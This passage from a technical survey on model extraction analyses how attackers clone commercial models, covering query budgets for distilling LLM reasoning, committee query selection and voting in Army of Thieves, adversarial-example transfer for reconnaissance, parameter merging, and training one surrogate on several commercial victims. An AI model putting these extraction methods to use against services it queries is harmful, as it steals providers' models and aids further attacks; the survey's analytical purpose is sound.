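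The 1,000 examples in *s1* took far more than 1,000 queries to produce. Muennighoff and colleagues first collected Gemini's reasoning for 59,000 questions, then chose 1,000 of them for quality, difficulty and variety. They judged difficulty partly by the length of Gemini's reasoning, which an attacker can't see before paying for the answer. When they trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn at random, it solved 11 of the 30 problems. It solved 16 when trained on all 59,000. A difference of three or four problems out of 30 could be chance, but the random sample better shows what an attacker can achieve with 1,000 queries.

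These gains are consistent with the benchmark, where 1,000 answers changed almost nothing, because the answers were very different. Most of the benchmark's queries were everyday requests, and its Llama surrogate could already handle most of these. In *s1*, every example demonstrated a long chain of reasoning, which the surrogate had not learned to produce. *LIMO* argues that such a model already has the mathematical knowledge from pretraining, and that a few good examples are enough to teach it to use that knowledge. On this view, a small budget is enough to bring out an ability that the surrogate nearly has, but would do much less for a surrogate that lacks the knowledge.

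Extraction also depends on which outputs the provider exposes. An attacker can't collect 1,000 chains of reasoning from a provider that returns only a final answer or a summary.

### Does imitation copy style more than ability?

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) argued in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* that imitation mainly copies a victim's style. They trained open models with up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers to a broad range of requests. Human raters judged about 70% of the surrogates' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But the surrogates hardly improved on tests of knowledge and programming, and some got worse. The surrogates had learned to sound confident and well organised, which raters easily mistake for being right.

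The same study found that imitating ChatGPT on a single task worked much better than imitating it broadly. On a test of factual questions, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 20% before imitation training. Broad imitation lowered this to 15%, while training on about 6,000 question-and-answer pairs that ChatGPT wrote for this kind of test raised it to 27%. ChatGPT itself scored 31%. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a better starting model would help an attacker more than additional broad imitation.

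Later evidence mostly supports this division between broad and narrow imitation. In the Llama experiments of Liu and colleagues, broad imitation left average accuracy about the same. QEDKS and LoRD gained 10 points or more on particular tests where their surrogates had started out doing badly. But the benchmark's result for Model Leeching is the opposite of what the objection predicts, since the surrogate lost nearly all resemblance to the victim's style and still did as well as plain imitation on average.

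The results on reasoning are harder to classify because writing out intermediate steps is partly a matter of style but also leads to more correct answers. Copying the style can therefore improve the ability. Mathematics problems test this ability better than human ratings of how good the answers look, because a fluent solution with the wrong result still counts as wrong.

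## Letting several extracted models vote

Several surrogates trained on the same recorded answers can vote on each new input without more queries to the target model, but the attacker has to run all of them for every prediction. The gain in accuracy over a single surrogate depends mainly on how often the surrogates make the same mistakes.

### When the majority is right

Suppose a question has two possible answers and five surrogates vote on it. Each is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent, so a mistake by one surrogate doesn't make a mistake by another more likely. The majority is right when at least three of the five are, which has a probability of

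10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.2048 + 0.4096 + 0.3277 = 0.942

There are 10 ways to choose which three of the five surrogates are right, and 5 ways to choose which four are right. The vote raises accuracy from 80% to 94.2%. But if all five surrogates make identical errors, the majority is right 80% of the time, the same as each surrogate alone.

Real surrogates fall in between. Suppose all five are wrong on the same 10% of inputs and make independent errors on the rest. To be right 80% of the time overall, each must be right on eight ninths of the remaining inputs. The majority is then right on 98.8% of those remaining inputs, or 89.0% of all inputs. More voters could add only about one more percentage point, because voting can't correct the errors on the shared 10%.

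A majority vote can even be less accurate than the individual surrogates. Five surrogates that are each right 80% of the time cast one wrong vote per input on average. If every input got either three wrong votes or none, one input in three would get a wrong majority, and accuracy would fall to 66.7%, though such a pattern would be an odd coincidence.

With more than two classes, the wrong votes may split between several answers, so the right answer can win with only two votes out of five. The two-class figures therefore slightly underestimate the accuracy of voting on tasks such as CIFAR-10.

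### Average error minus disagreement

Surrogates that give scores can average them instead of voting, and here an exact formula shows what the ensemble gains. Let f₁, …, f_M be the scores of M surrogates for one class, f̄ their average, and t the target. Then

(f̄ − t)² = (1/M) · Σ (fᵢ − t)² − (1/M) · Σ (fᵢ − f̄)²

The squared error of the average prediction equals the members' average squared error minus their disagreement, which is the average squared distance between their predictions and the average prediction. This follows from writing each member's error, fᵢ − t, as (fᵢ − f̄) + (f̄ − t), squaring it and averaging over the members. The cross terms cancel because deviations from an average add up to zero.

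For example, suppose the victim gives an image a probability of 0.9 for cat, and five surrogates give it 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0. The surrogates' average squared error is 0.03 and their disagreement is 0.02. Averaging their scores gives 0.8, which has a squared error of 0.01.

Disagreement is never negative, so the averaged score is at least as good as the average member. It may still be worse than the best member, as in this example, where the fourth surrogate matches the victim exactly. Adding a poor surrogate increases both disagreement and average error, so it may make the averaged score worse. The target can be either the true answer or the victim's, so the formula covers both accuracy and fidelity in scores. It doesn't cover majority votes, which can do worse than the average voter.

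### Choosing queries by committee

Several surrogates can also help to choose the queries. A single surrogate can only indicate how uncertain it is, while a committee also shows where its members disagree. Let n_k be the number of members that vote for class k. The vote entropy of an input is

H_vote = −Σₖ (n_k / M) · ln(n_k / M)

Consensus entropy uses the members' probabilities instead of their votes. If pᵢₖ is the probability that member i gives to class k, then

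p̄ₖ = (1/M) · Σᵢ pᵢₖ and H_cons = −Σₖ p̄ₖ · ln p̄ₖ

The two rules can rank the same images differently. Take a committee of five and three classes:

| Image | Members' probabilities for cat, dog and frog | Votes | Vote entropy | Consensus entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | three give 0.98, 0.01, 0.01; two give 0.01, 0.98, 0.01 | 3 cat, 2 dog | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| B | all five give 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 | 5 cat | 0 | 1.09 |

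Vote entropy selects A, where the members make confident but conflicting predictions, so at least two must be wrong. Consensus entropy selects B, where every member is equally uncertain. A single surrogate would also have been uncertain about B, but it could have been confident about A.

Vote entropy is also coarse. Five votes can split in only seven ways, from unanimity to five different answers, so in a pool of a million images a great many will have the same score. Consensus entropy rarely produces ties.

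Disagreement may also be a sign of a useless query, as Krishna and colleagues found with nonsense text. Choosing queries by committee could likewise waste them on photographs unrelated to the victim's task.

### The *Army of Thieves* experiment

*Army of Thieves* used a committee of models both to choose the queries and to vote on the final answer. Its five members were AlexNet, ResNet-34, MobileNetV3, DenseNet121 and EfficientNet-B2, standard image classifiers with very different designs. All five were pretrained on ImageNet.

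The victims were four ResNet-34 classifiers that returned only hard labels. Their accuracies were 92.18% on CIFAR-10, 61.38% on CIFAR-100, 78.43% on Caltech-256 (256 kinds of object) and 77.11% on CUBS-200 (200 species of bird). The attack drew its 30,000 queries from the 1.2 million photographs of ImageNet. It used 3,000 for a validation set and sent the other 27,000 in ten equal batches. It chose the first batch at random and each later one by vote entropy or consensus entropy. After every batch, all five members trained on all the answers so far.

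Once the budget ran out, the attack added pseudo-labels. It accepted an image only if all five ensemble members gave it the same label with a probability of at least 0.9 and the label stayed the same after a small alteration such as mirroring. It accepted at most 100 images per class to keep the classes balanced. The final ensemble chose a label if at least three members voted for it. This rule doesn't cover cases where no label gets three votes, which could happen often with 200 bird species.

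The researchers compared their results with random selection, ActiveThief, and *Black-Box Dissector* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2021). *Black-Box Dissector* covers the part of an image that the surrogate relies on most, then queries the victim again. If the label changes, the attacker learns the victim's next-ranked class, which a hard label normally hides. Each table cell gives accuracy, then fidelity, in percent.

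| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CUBS-200 | Caltech-256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 75.64 / 76.88 | 43.00 / 42.78 | 33.78 / 36.90 | 59.01 / 61.17 |
| ActiveThief, entropy | 74.21 / 75.26 | 40.59 / 40.80 | 29.43 / 32.05 | 54.14 / 56.28 |
| ActiveThief, k-centre | 74.24 / 75.71 | 42.29 / 42.77 | 34.64 / 37.68 | 58.84 / 61.19 |
| *Black-Box Dissector* | 80.47 / 82.14 | 14.32 / 15.37 | 36.28 / 39.07 | 61.41 / 63.61 |
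| The same, with k-centre | 79.27 / 80.84 | 12.20 / 13.38 | 44.43 / 48.46 | 63.75 / 66.34 |
| Committee, consensus entropy | 81.90 / 82.97 | 48.62 / 49.90 | 38.83 / 41.68 | 62.76 / 64.92 |
| The same, with pseudo-labels | 82.50 / 83.62 | 50.09 / 51.76 | 39.29 / 42.19 | 60.81 / 63.03 |
| Consensus entropy with k-centre | 81.59 / 82.64 | 49.68 / 50.44 | 45.85 / 50.17 | 68.21 / 69.65 |
| Committee, vote entropy | 82.93 / 83.82 | 47.86 / 47.95 | 33.32 / 36.46 | 64.75 / 66.10 |
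| The same, with pseudo-labels | 83.06 / 84.12 | 49.90 / 49.85 | 30.79 / 33.58 | 62.57 / 63.78 |

A version of the committee performed best on each of the four datasets. Neither selection rule was reliably better, since vote entropy outperformed random selection on CIFAR-10 and Caltech-256 but did slightly worse on the bird dataset.

Pseudo-labels raised accuracy in five of eight cases and lowered it in three, including both on Caltech-256. The researchers blame class imbalance, because the committee is confident about only some classes and training on those makes it forget the others. On CIFAR-10, the limit of 100 images per class allowed at most 1,000 pseudo-labels alongside 27,000 real answers, so their small effect is unsurprising.

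According to its abstract, *Army of Thieves* beats the basic versions of earlier attacks by at least 3%. On CIFAR-10 this holds only as a relative improvement, since the lead over *Black-Box Dissector* is 2.6 percentage points. Part of that lead may come from training settings. In *Black-Box Dissector*'s own tests, doubling the weight decay, a setting that discourages large parameters, raised accuracy from 80.47% to 81.65% with the same single ResNet-34.

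The comparison has other weaknesses. Except on CIFAR-100, the figures for ActiveThief and *Black-Box Dissector* are identical to those in the *Black-Box Dissector* paper, so they come from attacks on different victim models, although the victims were about equally accurate. On CIFAR-100, *Black-Box Dissector* reached only a third of the accuracy of random selection. It had beaten its competitors on every dataset its inventors tried, so something probably went wrong when others ran it on CIFAR-100.

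### Separating the vote from the voters

The competing attacks all used one ResNet-34, while the committee had four other networks as well. The following table gives the accuracy of each member on its own, at its best, in percent:

| Member | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CUBS-200 | Caltech-256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 63.93 | 41.56 | 21.12 | 41.87 |
| ResNet-34 | 74.21 | 43.77 | 36.29 | 59.37 |
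| MobileNetV3 | 79.53 | 43.62 | 33.70 | 60.90 |
| DenseNet121 | 80.55 | 44.60 | 36.64 | 60.75 |
| EfficientNet-B2 | 87.61 | 50.33 | 36.33 | 65.75 |

On CIFAR-10, EfficientNet alone was 4.6 points more accurate than the best ensemble, and an attacker would need much less computation to run it than to run an ensemble. EfficientNet was also the most accurate of the five networks on ImageNet, at 80.6% compared with 56.5% for AlexNet, so its lead on CIFAR-10 probably reflects what it could do before the attack.

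The table below uses these figures to split the ensemble's lead over random selection into three parts, in percentage points of accuracy. The first row compares the ResNet-34 member, which trained on the committee's queries, with the ResNet-34 trained on random ones. The second compares the average member with the ResNet-34 member. The third compares the vote with the average member, using whichever selection rule did better and leaving out pseudo-labels and k-centre.

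| Source of the gain | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CUBS-200 | Caltech-256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committee's choice of queries | −1.4 | +0.8 | +2.5 | +0.4 |
| Other networks beside the ResNet-34 | +3.0 | +1.0 | −3.5 | −1.6 |
| Voting | +5.8 | +3.8 | +6.0 | +7.0 |
| Total | +7.3 | +5.6 | +5.0 | +5.7 |
| Vote compared with the best member | −4.7 | −1.7 | +2.2 | −1.0 |

Voting accounts for most of the ensemble's lead over random selection. But the vote beat the best single member on just one of the four datasets, so it only makes up for the weaker members. The ensemble-based sample selection in the attack's title is disappointing. Letting the committee choose the queries made little difference to the ResNet-34 and made it slightly worse on CIFAR-10.

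The split is approximate. The member figures are each network's best, so comparing them with the vote understates the gain from voting. *Army of Thieves* also doesn't report how much its results vary between runs, so differences of a point may be due to chance.

Voting improved on the best member more often in fidelity than in accuracy. Of the eight ensembles built without pseudo-labels or k-centre (two selection rules on each of four datasets), four had higher fidelity than any member, but only one was more accurate than its best member. On Caltech-256, for instance, the vote-entropy ensemble agreed with the victim on 66.10% of test images, compared with 63.92% for EfficientNet.

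The experiment does not include an EfficientNet trained on 27,000 randomly chosen queries. If this did as well as the EfficientNet in the committee, the attacker would not need the committee on CIFAR-10. The attacker could also compare the committee's members on the 3,000 validation answers and keep the best one. But those answers are for ImageNet photographs, so the network that best predicts them may not be the best at the victim's task.

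Giving every member one vote also wastes information about who is reliable. If errors were independent and there were two classes, the best weight for a member that is right with probability p would be

ln(p / (1 − p))

The CIFAR-10 accuracies give a weight of 1.96 for EfficientNet and 0.57 for AlexNet, so EfficientNet's vote should count more than three times as much as AlexNet's. But in the experiment, the two votes counted equally.

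Better queries can raise accuracy more than voting does. Adding the k-centre rule to consensus entropy raised accuracy on the bird dataset by 7.0 points, more than the vote did. With the same rule and a single ResNet-34, *Black-Box Dissector* came within 1.4 points of the ensemble. On CIFAR-10, Oliynyk and colleagues reached 88.21% accuracy with one pretrained ResNet-18 and 20,000 queries, compared with the ensemble's 83.06% with 30,000. Their images came from CINIC-10, which has the same ten classes as the victim's task, while the ensemble's came from a collection of general photographs.

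### The more accurate surrogate can be the worse copy

*Army of Thieves* also used adversarial examples to test how well its surrogates would serve for reconnaissance. These are inputs altered slightly to make a model misclassify them. An attacker creates them on a surrogate in the hope that they will also fool the victim, and the share that do is the transfer rate. It is high when the two models have similar decision boundaries, which agreement on ordinary images can't establish.

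On CIFAR-10, the individual members compared as follows, in percent:

| Member | Accuracy | Fidelity | Transfer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 63.93 | 64.31 | 59.66 |
| ResNet-34 | 74.21 | 75.33 | 97.64 |
| MobileNetV3 | 79.53 | 80.62 | 52.41 |
| DenseNet121 | 80.55 | 81.30 | 71.64 |
| EfficientNet-B2 | 87.61 | 87.12 | 54.81 |

EfficientNet had the highest accuracy and fidelity, but its adversarial examples fooled the victim less often than those of AlexNet, which was 24 points less accurate. The ResNet-34, which had the same architecture as the victim, was fourth in accuracy, but its adversarial examples fooled the victim by far the most often. The researchers concluded that EfficientNet and MobileNet had learned the task well without learning the victim's decision boundaries.

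Comparing accuracy with fidelity supports this. Fidelity minus accuracy equals the share of inputs on which the surrogate copies a mistake of the victim, minus the share on which it corrects one. EfficientNet was the only member whose accuracy exceeded its fidelity, which it did on three of the four datasets. There it corrected more of the victim's mistakes than it copied, which helps an attacker who wants an accurate model but not someone who wants to study those mistakes. The difference is only half a point on CIFAR-10, and the accuracy and fidelity figures may come from different stages of the attack, but the difference is 1.8 points on Caltech-256.

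The paper's figure for transfer, 21% more than earlier attacks, compares 97.64% for the ResNet-34 with 76.63% for *Black-Box Dissector*. The 97.64% comes from a single member, so voting didn't contribute to the gain. The gain is surprising because the ResNet-34 in the earlier attack was six points more accurate. One possible explanation, which the experiment doesn't rule out, is that the victim and the ResNet-34 member started from the same public ImageNet parameters and kept some of the same weaknesses, regardless of what the member learned from the queries.

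Transfer rates also depend heavily on how strongly the attacker alters the images. Oliynyk and colleagues measured rates between 0% and 16% with a method that makes very small changes, and argue that scores from different papers aren't comparable. The five members' rates are still comparable with each other, since all five attacked the same victim with alterations of the same maximum size.

### How much fidelity random training costs

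Voting should help most when the surrogates differ for no good reason. Training a neural network involves chance, because the parameters start from random values and the examples arrive in random order. Jagielski and colleagues measured how much this matters. They labelled a set of clothing pictures with a victim's answers, trained surrogates on those labels again and again, and controlled each source of chance separately. With ten runs in each condition, the average agreement in percent was:

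| Test inputs | Same starting values and order as the victim | Same order only | Same starting values only | Both different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures | 93.7 | 93.2 | 93.1 | 93.4 |
| Adversarial examples | 73.6 | 65.4 | 65.3 | 67.1 |
| Random pixels | 65.7 | 60.2 | 59.0 | 60.2 |

Even surrogates trained from the same starting values, on the same data in the same order, didn't match exactly. Graphics processors don't always perform additions in the same order, and training can magnify the resulting tiny rounding differences. Controlling the other sources of chance hardly increased agreement on ordinary pictures. The surrogates agreed most on typical examples of a class, so they differed mainly on unusual pictures.

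Xiao and colleagues found a similar limit on CIFAR images. They gave ActiveThief the victim's architecture, starting parameters, training data and training settings, but it reached only 94.25% fidelity. They attribute this to ordinary training, which is designed for learning a task rather than copying a particular model.

Averaging can remove only part of this limit, because the victim is also the product of a single random run. Suppose that training produces a model that answers "shirt" for a certain picture with probability p, where p is at least one half, and "coat" otherwise. The victim is one such model and the surrogate another. They disagree with probability

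2p(1 − p)

A vote among very many surrogates always gives "shirt", so it disagrees with the victim only when the victim happened to learn "coat", which has probability

1 − p

Voting reduces disagreement from 42% to 30% when p is 0.7, and from 9.5% to 5% when p is 0.95. The relative reduction approaches one half as p approaches 1, and is zero when p is 0.5.

A surrogate with 93.4% fidelity on clothing pictures disagrees with the victim on 6.6% of them. By this calculation, even a vote among unlimited surrogates would leave at least 3.3% disagreement, so fidelity could rise to 96.7% at most. Nobody appears to have tested this on the surrogates of Jagielski and colleagues, who reported agreement for single models. The calculation also treats the victim as another surrogate, but the surrogates train on the victim's answers and may pick up some of its accidental choices. If most of them do, a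 vote could reproduce those choices and exceed the limit.

### Errors that the surrogates share

Surrogates trained on the same answers have the same gaps. If the attacker never sent a picture of a certain bird, none of the surrogates was trained on the victim's answer for it, and all five may misclassify it in the same way. Pretraining on the same photographs also causes shared errors. If the victim consistently calls lynxes cats, surrogates that have learned this will vote for "cat" every time, which lowers accuracy but increases fidelity to the victim.

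On CIFAR-10, the five networks evidently shared many errors, even though they differed widely in design. If their errors had been independent, at least three networks would have been right on about 92% of the test images. The actual ensemble was right on 82.93%, so its error rate was about twice what it would have been with independent errors. Five copies of the same network, trained from different starting values, would probably share even more errors.

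Voting can also remove the victim's errors that some surrogates did copy. In one experiment by Oliynyk and colleagues, a surrogate copied 98.44% of the victim's correct answers but only 21.13% of its errors. Suppose five such surrogates each had the same chance of copying any given error, independently of one another. At least three would agree on the victim's wrong answer for only 6.7% of its errors, so a majority vote would copy about two thirds fewer errors than a single surrogate. An attacker wants these errors for reconnaissance. Fidelity would still rise slightly, from 93.5% to 94.0%, because the vote would copy almost all the correct answers. In reality, some errors are easier to copy than others, so the vote would lose fewer of them.

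Training on different answers from the victim can fill a gap that all the surrogates share, whereas adding more surrogates can't. The k-centre rule's large gain on the bird dataset fits this explanation, because more varied queries change what every surrogate learns.

### Ensembles since *Army of Thieves*

Independent replications of this experiment are hard to find, as are later attacks that use a vote among many surrogates. Oliynyk and colleagues included the experiment's CIFAR-10 scores in a comparison of attacks but used single surrogates in their own experiments. Xiao and colleagues tried to raise fidelity by changing how they trained a single surrogate.

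Papers on model extraction often use the word "ensemble" for something other than a group of extracted models. Pal and colleagues used it for a combination of two selection rules. In the title of *CaBaGE*, by Rosenthal and colleagues, it refers to a set of eight generators. DisGUIDE had already averaged the predictions of two surrogates when *Army of Thieves* claimed to be the first attack with an ensemble of them.

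*Army of Thieves* also suggests that an ensemble would lead to functional equivalence. Its results don't support this, since its best ensemble disagreed with the CIFAR-10 victim on 16% of ordinary test images. The researchers limited the ensemble to five members for lack of computing power, and left how to choose good members to future work. On their figures, choosing the right member would have helped more on CIFAR-10 than letting all five vote.

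## Merging extracted models and learning from several victims

An attacker who relies on a vote has to run every surrogate for every prediction. To avoid this, the attacker can combine the surrogates into one model, either by training a new surrogate on the ensemble's answers or by averaging the surrogates' parameters. Neither method requires more queries to the victim. The attacker can also query several victims and train one surrogate on all their answers, which usually takes more queries but can add information that one victim lacks. Extraction researchers have directly tested training on several victims, but nearly all the evidence on compressing and averaging models comes from people combining models they own or may freely use.

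### Compressing an ensemble into one surrogate

Compression is distillation with the ensemble as the teacher:

1. The attacker gathers unlabelled inputs, such as the photographs left in the query pool when the budget ran out.
2. The ensemble labels them, usually by averaging its members' scores.
3. A single new surrogate trains on these labels, often together with the victim's recorded answers.

The five networks in *Army of Thieves* have about 105 million parameters in total, while EfficientNet-B2 alone has 9.1 million. Compressing the ensemble into a network the size of EfficientNet-B2 would remove more than 90% of the parameters.

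*Different Corpora, Different Skills?* (2026) used this method to train language models with 58 million parameters. The student learned from both real text and the averaged logits of two larger teachers, divided by a "temperature" of 2. This division gives less likely tokens more probability. If the averaged logits for three tokens are 4, 2 and 0, the probabilities are 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 without the division, and 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 with it. The researchers also trained the same student without teachers, to separate the effect of distillation from that of the text. A test of compression in extraction would need a similar baseline, a single surrogate trained only on the victim's recorded answers.

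A compressed surrogate loses information about how much the ensemble's members disagree. If three members give "cat" a probability of nearly 100% and two do the same for "dog", the average is about the same as if all five had given "cat" 60% and "dog" 40%. The surrogate also copies the ensemble's mistakes and adds some of its own. If the ensemble agrees with the victim on 84% of inputs and the surrogate agrees with the ensemble on 95%, the surrogate's fidelity to the victim is between 79% and 89%. It is likely to be below 84% if the surrogate's errors are unrelated to the ensemble's.

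*Army of Thieves* came closest to testing compression in model extraction. Its ensemble labelled leftover images, but the five members then trained on these labels themselves, with mixed results, so the attacker still had five models to run. Compression should work for an attacker as it does for anyone else, since the attacker has full access to the surrogates, but it can't add information about the victim that the ensemble never learned.

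### Why averaging parameters needs a shared starting point

Averaging parameters requires models with the same architecture, but it can fail even then. For example, a network could have one input x and two ReLU units, and output 2 · max(x, 0) + 3 · max(−x, 0). A second network with the same two units in the opposite order gives the same output for every input, such as 10 for x = 5 and 15 for x = −5. But in the average of the two, each unit's input weight is (1 − 1)/2 = 0, so the averaged network outputs 0 for every input.

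Two networks trained from different random starting parameters are likely to have their units in different orders. Averaging them requires first matching up the units, which is called neuron alignment. Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model mostly avoid this problem, because each unit starts with the same role and usually changes little. Models whose parameters lie between theirs also tend to work well.

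Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues popularised the technique in 2022 with "model soups". They averaged the weights of several fine-tuned versions of one pretrained model, either all at once or by adding versions one at a time and keeping those that improved the average. The averaged model generalised better than single versions and took no longer to run than one model.

### Merging fine-tuned language models

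Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, tested whether this works for models that nobody trained with merging in mind. They took four open base models and twelve public fine-tuned versions of each, merged random subsets, and measured average accuracy on 16 tests. One of the six merging methods was Task Arithmetic. If W₀ stands for the base model's parameters and Wᵢ for those of version i, the merged model is

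W = W₀ + λ · Σ αᵢ · (Wᵢ − W₀)

With λ = 1 and every αᵢ equal to 1/n, this is the plain average of n versions. The table shows the base model's accuracy in percent, then differences from it in percentage points.

| Base model | Accuracy | Average single version | Two merged | All twelve merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 50.3 | −0.85 | −0.27 | +0.89 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.9 | −1.28 | +0.38 | +1.56 |
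| Qwen3 4B | 55.3 | −1.34 | −0.09 | +0.88 |
| Qwen3 8B | 58.8 | −0.97 | −0.09 | +0.74 |

Merging two versions gained nothing on average, and merging twelve gained about one point. More elaborate methods did no better. TIES-Merging, which discards small and contradictory changes, gained 0.13 points on average with twelve versions, and Iso-C, which rescales the combined change so that no direction dominates, lost 5.36 points.

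Hitit and colleagues also report that Task Arithmetic beat the best single version for three of the four base models, but their numbers for this comparison are inconsistent. They give the best version of Qwen3 4B an average accuracy of 54.5%, yet report that a quarter of its versions beat the base model's 55.3%. The gains over the base models don't depend on this comparison.

An attacker can easily meet the main condition for merging by training every surrogate from the same open model. The surrogates would also all be trained to imitate one victim, unlike the public versions in this study, which makes conflicts less likely. But they would share more of their errors, so averaging would correct fewer of them. No published extraction experiment appears to have tested this. The networks in *Army of Thieves* had different architectures, so they couldn't be averaged.

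Averaging students of different teachers is riskier. In *The Whole Is Greater Than the Sum of Its Parts*, Cui, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested Merge-of-Thought, a method that fine-tunes a separate copy of a student on each teacher's written reasoning and then averages the copies. With Llama 3.1 8B as the student, merging raised accuracy on 500 mathematics problems from 46.0% to 50.8%, but ordinary distillation from one teacher reached 52.6%. With that student, merging also lowered accuracy on simpler word problems from 87.0% to 85.0%. With a Qwen student, merging reached 81.6% on the 500 problems, compared with 77.4% for ordinary distillation. Each method ran with its original settings, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of merging.

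### One surrogate, several commercial victims

Xu, He and colleagues (2021), in *Student Surpasses Teacher*, attacked pairs of commercial services. They sent the same inputs to both services in a pair, pooled the answers and trained one pretrained model on them. Google's and IBM's services classified the sentiment of film reviews and financial texts and returned soft labels. Google's and Bing's services translated legal texts and the Koran from German to English. The scores below are accuracy in percent for sentiment and BLEU for translation, measured against human answers.

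| Task | Google | IBM or Bing | Surrogate of Google | Surrogate of IBM or Bing | Surrogate of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 84.62 | 87.26 | 88.26 | 89.17 | 89.75 |
| Financial texts | 68.35 | 58.73 | 83.85 | 85.01 | 89.82 |
| Legal translation | 30.43 | 34.22 | 31.99 | 35.45 | 34.94 |
| Koran translation | 14.31 | 13.24 | 14.63 | 13.71 | 15.25 |

Surrogates trained on the outputs of both victims beat each victim on all four tasks, but every surrogate trained on a single victim's outputs also beat that victim. On financial texts, the single-victim surrogates already achieved most of the gain. Xu and colleagues attribute this to domain adaptation, since the surrogates were trained on the same kind of text they were tested on, while the victim services were built for general use. Pretraining probably helped as well. A surrogate that learns the general pattern can also avoid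 many of a victim's mistakes if those mistakes are scattered.

This contradicts a claim in the theoretical paper *Multi-Teacher Ensemble Distillation* (2026) that a student of one teacher can at best match that teacher. The paper's argument for using several teachers, that averaging cancels errors they don't share, is more plausible.

Adding the second victim raised accuracy by 4.8 points on financial texts and by 0.6 points on film reviews, which is about as much as results varied between runs. On legal texts, where Bing was clearly the better translator, adding Google's answers slightly lowered the surrogate's score and tripled the price from $3,396 to $10,218.

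In another experiment, the researchers split a training set into four parts and trained a separate victim on each, then compared these with a single victim trained on the whole set. On film reviews, a surrogate of all four victims scored 89.18%, compared with an average of 87.15% for surrogates of just one of the four and 88.58% for a surrogate of the victim trained on the whole set. On legal translation, the surrogate of all four scored 22.97, lower than the 23.82 for the surrogate of the victim trained on the whole set.

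### When the victims disagree

The simplest way to handle a conflict is to keep both answers. Suppose Google gives a sentence a probability of 0.9 of being positive and IBM gives it 0.3. If vₖ(c) is the probability that victim k gives to class c, the average loss over K victims is

(1/K) · Σₖ [−Σ_c vₖ(c) · ln s(c)] = −Σ_c v̄(c) · ln s(c)

where v̄ is the average of the victims' answers. Training on the pooled answers therefore pushes the surrogate towards the average, which here is 0.6. When Xu and colleagues averaged the scores before training instead, the results were practically the same on film reviews and within about a point on financial texts.

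If two victims return different hard labels, averaging gives each label a weight of one half, so the surrogate can't learn from the average which is right. A third victim would break the tie if there are only two classes. Voting is harder with free text, because two good translations of the same sentence rarely match. When the text contains a final answer, as with mathematics problems, the attacker can take a majority vote on the answers and train the surrogate on the reasoning of the victims in the majority.

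Other methods give each teacher a weight. *CoMAD* (2025), which trains image models, scores teacher m by

eₘ = similarity to the student + average similarity to the other teachers

and gives it the weight exp(eₘ/τ) / Σₖ exp(eₖ/τ), where a smaller τ favours the top scores more strongly. Suppose teachers A and B have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.1 to C, and all three have a similarity of 0.5 to the student. Their scores are 1.0, 1.0 and 0.6, and with τ = 0.2 their weights are 47%, 47% and 6%. This protects the student from a teacher that makes odd mistakes, but it also silences a teacher that is right when the others are wrong.

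Cui and colleagues weight each teacher's reasoning by how well it agrees with the other teachers' reasoning, how much it helps the student reach the correct answer, and how surprising it is to the student. Leaving out agreement lowered scores by about 5%. An attacker could apply this method to text from commercial models, but only for questions whose correct answers the attacker already knows.

An attacker may also pick one teacher for each input. *Every Token Needs Its Own Teacher* (2026) picks a teacher separately for each token, which worked better on competition mathematics than using any single teacher, picking one at random, or averaging all the teachers' losses. It uses on-policy distillation, in which the student writes an answer and the teachers score its tokens. Few commercial services will score a customer's own text this way.

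FuseLLM, which Wan, Huang and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains a single model to match the output distributions of several open language models. It runs these models on the same text and records the probabilities they give to each next token. Because the models divide text into tokens differently, it first matches up their tokens. In one version, it keeps the probabilities from whichever model predicted the text best, and trains the single model on these and on the text itself. This is permitted distillation between models with public parameters. An attacker who receives only text, or the probabilities of a few tokens, can't do the same, but can still choose among complete answers.

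Choosing among complete answers can use many queries. *Distilling Long-CoT Reasoning through Collaborative Step-wise Multi-Teacher Decoding* (2026) tested a method in which another language model merges the teachers' finished reasoning into a single text. If three teachers each answer 817 questions four times, this method takes about 9,800 answers to produce 817 training examples.

### One teacher or several with the same number of examples

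Xu and colleagues sent every input to both victims, so the surrogate trained on both victims' answers had twice as many answers as the surrogates trained on one victim's. They didn't test a surrogate trained on one victim's answers to twice as many inputs. For film reviews, they report 9,613 queries per victim, which is the size of the whole dataset, including 1,821 test sentences not used in training.

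Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, fine-tuned Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on answers to a set of about 15,000 prompts. The answers to the same prompts came either from one Llama model or from several models by different developers. Training on several sources rather than one kept the fine-tuned models' output more varied and made them better at predicting human text, as measured by perplexity.

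However, the single source was always a Llama model, as was the model being trained, so part of the advantage may come from learning from an unfamiliar model rather than from several. Schaffelder and Gatt also measured perplexity and variety here, not the share of correct answers, so the comparison doesn't show that several victims make a more accurate surrogate for the same budget.

Studies disagree on whether learning from several teachers makes a student more accurate. *Learning Task-Agnostic Representations through Multi-Teacher Distillation* (2025) trained models that turn text into lists of numbers for search and similar tasks, and found that adding three weaker teachers to the strongest one improved the student. In *Reliability Gated Multi-Teacher Distillation for Low Resource Abstractive Summarization* (2026), neither of two methods for weighting several teachers beat ordinary fine-tuning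 of a Qwen 2.5 student. Increasing the training data from 20,000 to 141,000 examples helped more than any change to the weighting. If this holds for extraction, an attacker with a fixed budget may do better by sending new inputs to one victim than by sending the same inputs to a second.

The most capable victim may not be the best one for a small query budget either. *When Less Data Favors Smaller Teachers* (2026) found that a student with little data can learn more from a smaller teacher. Shifting weight from a large teacher to a small one as data was removed helped most when little data was left. Selecting good examples improved results further.

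### Conflict and forgetting

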